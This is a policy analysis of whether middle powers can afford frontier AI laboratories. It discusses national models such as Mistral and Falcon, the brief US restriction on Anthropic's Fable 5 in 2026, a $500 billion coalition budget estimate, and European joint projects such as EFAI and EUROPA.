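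SEA-LION is meant to answer well in languages that general indexes mostly don't cover, so they are a poor test of it. Singapore has one of the world's highest densities of AI researchers, so a lack of skill probably isn't why it adapted existing models. Its home market is too small to recoup the cost of a frontier model, and some of the region's languages have too little good text to train one from scratch. Of the six countries, Singapore is the one whose spending most clearly matched its goals.

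### Distance over several generations

Unlike Chinese developers, none of the six countries has stayed a steady distance behind the frontier. South Korea comes closest by rank. In July 2025 Upstage's Solar Pro 2 was 12th on the Intelligence Index, just behind LG's EXAONE 4.0 (asiae.co.kr's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis*), and in August 2026 Motif 3 was 10th. But these models came from three different companies, and LG slipped back between those dates. A country with several good teams may hold its position even when no single team does, which is an argument for keeping some competition in the new Korean project.

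Those rankings also leave out a period when the six countries did poorly. At the end of April 2026, the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese, and the two best from elsewhere were American (Artificial Analysis, 2026). All six countries publish open-weight models, but none of theirs was among these twelve.

Mistral has the longest unbroken series of models from a single company. Its Mixtral model matched GPT-3.5 in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. There is no exact way to convert Large 4's points into months, but it trails the best Chinese open-weight models, which are roughly four months behind the frontier. Mistral's lag in late 2026 is therefore longer than theirs and could easily be as long as it was in 2023.

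Even that required funding to grow very fast. Mistral's first round in June 2023 raised €105 million, and the one in September 2026 raised 29 times as much. If the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year, it would have risen about 17-fold over the same period. The Technology Innovation Institute's training runs stayed the same size, and Falcon stopped being competitive within two years.

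## Whether a group of smaller countries could sustain a frontier laboratory

The middle powers (countries with substantial wealth or technology other than the United States and China) together have nearly as many AI researchers as the United States. Zeki counted about 213,000 authors and inventors in 2025 in eight European Union members plus Canada, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, against 220,520 in the United States. A shared laboratory could bring some of the middle powers' researchers together to work on one model with one set of chips. The idea gained attention in June 2026, when the American government cut foreigners off from one of the world's leading models.

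### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

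The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws, but weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

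Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

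The order responded to a domestic security worry and wasn't aimed at America's allies. That makes deliberate coercion look less likely, but it also means good relations with Washington would not have protected them.

### A budget of $500 billion

While the restriction was still in force, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model. He calls this an informed guess and says he is no expert on chips or data centres.

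| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying existing AI companies for their staff and technology | 25 |
| About 3 million chips, with data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
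| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's largest item works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the building. This price is plausible because it falls between what Israel paid per chip for its small supercomputer and what South Korea has budgeted per chip for newer ones. If the chips were all B200s, they would have equalled about 39% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But if the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same chips will equal less than 4% of it by the end of 2027.

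It is less clear whether 3 million chips would be enough. Leicht based the number on what he thought one major American laboratory had already scheduled, and those schedules have grown. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute now exceed the coalition's budget. However, much of that compute is for serving customers, and the coalition would need less for that purpose at first. The contracts may also run longer than four years. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said he expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it at $600 billion by December.

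Several smaller items also look too low. Leicht allows $25 billion for roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, but Mistral alone was worth more than €21 billion in September, or about $24 billion at $1.15 to the euro. He allows $3 billion for electricity, with another $10 billion in the same row for power stations and the grid. The electricity alone would cost about $7.7 billion if the data centres filled up steadily over four years and the price was $80 per megawatt-hour. His $3 billion for AI agents is closer, but the cost at list prices would be at least $3.4 billion if everyone on the project used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers did in October.

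The staff budget, by contrast, seems generous:

- Seven founders would share $2.5 billion, or about $360 million each.
- About 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion. Leicht puts their pay at $5 million to $8 million a year, which comes to only $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years.
- Another 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, or $3.3 million a year each.
- Compensation for shares that recruits would lose by leaving their current employers would cost at least $10 billion.

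These add up to $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up. He expects the project to pay more cash than American laboratories do because it couldn't offer shares that might soon be very valuable. The team size is realistic compared with the teams that built GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Even at these salaries, staff account for only 13% of the budget, while chips and data centres account for well over half.

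The project would cost $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of the combined economic output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely members. Rich countries have borrowed on that scale in emergencies, but as Leicht told Reed, no finance ministry is likely to pay its share of a speculative project with no business case.

### Hiring people who have done it before

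Pooling researchers largely solves the shortage that smaller countries face individually. Zeki counts about 166,000 authors and inventors in Canada, Australia and the eight EU members it covers. If one in twenty has the right skills, as in the earlier illustration, the laboratory could choose from about 8,300 people and would need fewer than 40% of them.

But very few of those 8,300 will have trained a frontier model, so Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from existing frontier laboratories, because they would bring unpublished methods with them. He describes this as a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. American laboratories already learn from one another this way, and Mistral's founders used experience from DeepMind and Meta. Europe also has many researchers abroad who might return, since it keeps only about 60% of its NeurIPS authors.

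Hiring a few engineers from an existing laboratory may soon no longer be enough to learn how it trains its models. Laboratories increasingly divide up their work so that each employee knows only part of it, and AI agents reduce the need for colleagues to share what they know. A rival can learn the whole training process by hiring one engineer who understands all of it, but if each engineer understands only a tenth, the rival has to hire at least ten, all from different teams.

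New recruits would also want the coding agents they were used to. The best ones are American, and Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. He hopes another company would sell access for the first year or so, until the project could build its own.

Access to the chips also depends on American consent, because Nvidia designs them and Washington can restrict their export. Leicht suggests threatening to withhold things that American companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korea makes much of the world's computer memory. The threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for chip sales to continue. But Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, since all three depend on American protection. Without them, the coalition would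 lose both its leverage over memory chips and the country that produced more notable models in 2025 than all the other middle powers combined.

### Full scale or nothing

Leicht's case for the project holds only if owning the best model brings a decisive economic or military advantage and the United States can't be trusted to share it. If either premise is false, importing American models is much cheaper. If both are true, he argues, building a fast follower would help little. Followers learn partly by studying the leading models and training on their answers, which they could not do if the best models were secret. They would also have weaker AI agents for their own research, so they could fall further behind each year.

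This leaves out intermediate cases such as the Fable restriction, which lasted less than three weeks and during which customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A model six months behind the frontier would be poor protection against permanent exclusion from a decisive technology, but it could keep a ministry's software running during a short interruption.

The plan also requires the United States to be hostile enough to withhold its best models, yet willing to sell 3 million chips to people trying to copy those models. Leicht recognises this problem and answers that Washington might not take the project seriously until it was well under way. That could work for a small laboratory, but an order for 3 million chips would be hard to overlook.

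### A fallback behind the frontier

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, proposes a cheaper approach in which middle powers would keep buying access to American models while national laboratories built open models as a fallback. Local companies and security services could adapt the open models using private data. The fallback would also strengthen a government's bargaining position with American suppliers. The laboratories would begin as separate national projects, because sharing costs and benefits between countries is difficult, and could merge later.

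The essay's main precedent is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel because the country lacked iron ore and capital. The government backed POSCO anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling it the world's most efficient steelmaker. POSCO shows that a state can create an advantage its country did not start with. But the company bought much of its early technology and training from Japanese steelmakers, whereas American AI laboratories are trying to keep their methods secret. Steelmaking also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, while the cost of the largest AI training runs has more than doubled every year.

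A national champion also carries a political risk. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that governments may push businesses to use the champion's inferior model, or put off hard decisions because they expect it to catch up soon. He still supports keeping a follower such as Mistral as a joint European fallback, provided it doesn't become an excuse to neglect imports. He therefore disagrees with the essay mostly about how much to spend and what to expect.

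A fallback also has to compete with free models. Mistral Large 4, for example, only tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download. Neither Meta nor the US government can switch off a copy already running on European chips. According to the essay, a fallback is still useful because companies may stop publishing new models, and governments can't safely use Chinese ones for sensitive work because someone could have hidden harmful behaviour in them. A publicly funded fallback is therefore mainly insurance against companies no longer releasing new free models, and is most useful to defence ministries and other users who can't accept Chinese ones.

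### Trading for guaranteed access

A country can instead make itself useful to the companies and governments that own frontier models. The London think tank Chatham House recommends four strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026): specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI powers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. A joint laboratory would be one way to share sovereignty. The Netherlands already specialises through ASML, and the United Arab Emirates has moved towards alignment by hosting data centres for American companies.

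Leicht also recommends this for now. In a compute-for-access deal, for example, a country with spare electricity would host data centres for an American developer and receive guaranteed use of its models. He distinguishes three dangers that such contracts should cover. A supplier might raise its prices, which a customer can resist by making its software work with several models. It might reduce supply when chips are scarce, so the customer should buy from data centres in different countries. The worst danger is a complete cut-off, and the only protection against that is to have secure domestic data centres and a fallback model.

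Contracts offer the least protection against that last danger. The June order came from the American government, and it applied to foreign customers regardless of what Anthropic had promised them. A host country could seize a data centre on its territory but might still be unable to run the model inside. Supply-chain leverage is also hard to use. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that a country can threaten to withhold a vital input only if it can withstand American retaliation, which could extend to trade or military support.

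However, cutting off allies would also hurt the United States, because American developers would lose foreign revenue that helps pay for their next models, and customers everywhere would look for other suppliers. This may be enough to prevent a long cut-off in normal times, but it didn't prevent a short one in June. For most countries, a trade deal with a modest fallback still seems more sensible, since it costs a small fraction of Leicht's budget and covers a short interruption like the one in June.

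### Joint projects in late 2026

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission also taking part, according to the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

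The laboratory would have 100 million chip-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4% of the number in Leicht's plan. Depending on the type of chip, a year's allocation could still supply roughly 30% to 65% of the operations needed to train Grok 4, if the laboratory used it for nothing else.

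EFAI, though, is a non-profit that will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, rather than copy the leading laboratories. A new design could make Europe's shortage of chips less important. Leicht considers such efforts worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, because American laboratories can also search for new designs and have far more chips to test them on.

The European Commission has also held a contest to build a single large model. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers, for one year. These conditions are almost certainly not comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models, although FCT,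 Portugal's research funding agency, says they are. Even if EuroHPC had 100,000 H100-class chips, EUROPA would get at most 2,500, and a year on those would provide about a sixteenth of the computation used for Grok 4.

The table compares the funding for these efforts with Leicht's estimate. It includes some national projects because a coalition would probably try to absorb them.

| Project | Money | Share of $500 billion |
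|---|---|---|
| EFAI, seven countries and the European Commission | More than €1 billion | 0.2% |
| Cohere, now combining with Germany's Aleph Alpha | About $1.6 billion raised by September 2025 | 0.3% |
| Mistral | About €5.8 billion raised since 2023 | 1.3% |
| South Korea's proposed frontier project | $7 billion, including matching private money | 1.4% |

All four together come to little more than 3% of the estimate. The largest European plan, a €50 billion equity fund for AI and quantum technology, would be about 12% of the estimate. But Gupta (2026) points out in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the fund depends on private investment that the EU can't compel, and that only part of it would go to AI.

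Eight large European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, also promised in December to work together on AI. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, a figure that describes hoped-for benefits rather than a budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) quotes President Macron saying "we can win this race". The pledge doesn't create a European laboratory, though the companies could become valuable customers for one.

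### Paying for the next model

Leicht thinks the coalition could deploy a frontier model within about two years of starting, if things went well. He estimates that the model would stay useful as a frontier system for about three months. The coalition would then have to pay for its successor.

Maintaining the coalition laboratory's original computing capacity and staff would cost about $55 billion a year, assuming that chips and servers make up $190 billion of the data-centre budget and last five years. Replacing them would cost $38 billion a year, salaries at Leicht's rates about $13 billion and electricity about $4 billion. To cover that, the laboratory would have to earn about 1.7 times as much as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, at an annual rate, or rely on subsidies. Maintaining the same capacity would not keep it at the frontier. If the cost of the largest training runs kept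 growing 2.4-fold a year, it would rise about 33-fold in four years.

Governments and companies with sensitive data might prefer the laboratory's models, and Leicht suggests that member countries could also protect it from American competition at first. This would do their businesses little harm if the model were as good as its rivals, but a lot if it were not. Governments could instead treat the laboratory like a defence contractor and subsidise it indefinitely. An annual $55 billion is about 0.2% of the likely members' economic output, so the harder problem is political. Funding would have to continue through elections in many countries, and the United States could offer any member a better deal to leave. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money at the start and lose their stake if they leave early.

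Existing public programmes mostly pay for a model rather than a laboratory. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that the contest EUROPA won would fund one project to train one model, and EUROPA's computing time ends after a year. A state that pays for one good model can fall behind within two years, as the Emirates did after Falcon. EFAI's allocation is at least annual, which would let its researchers learn from one experiment and try another. But its members would have to increase that allocation every year to stay the same distance from the frontier.
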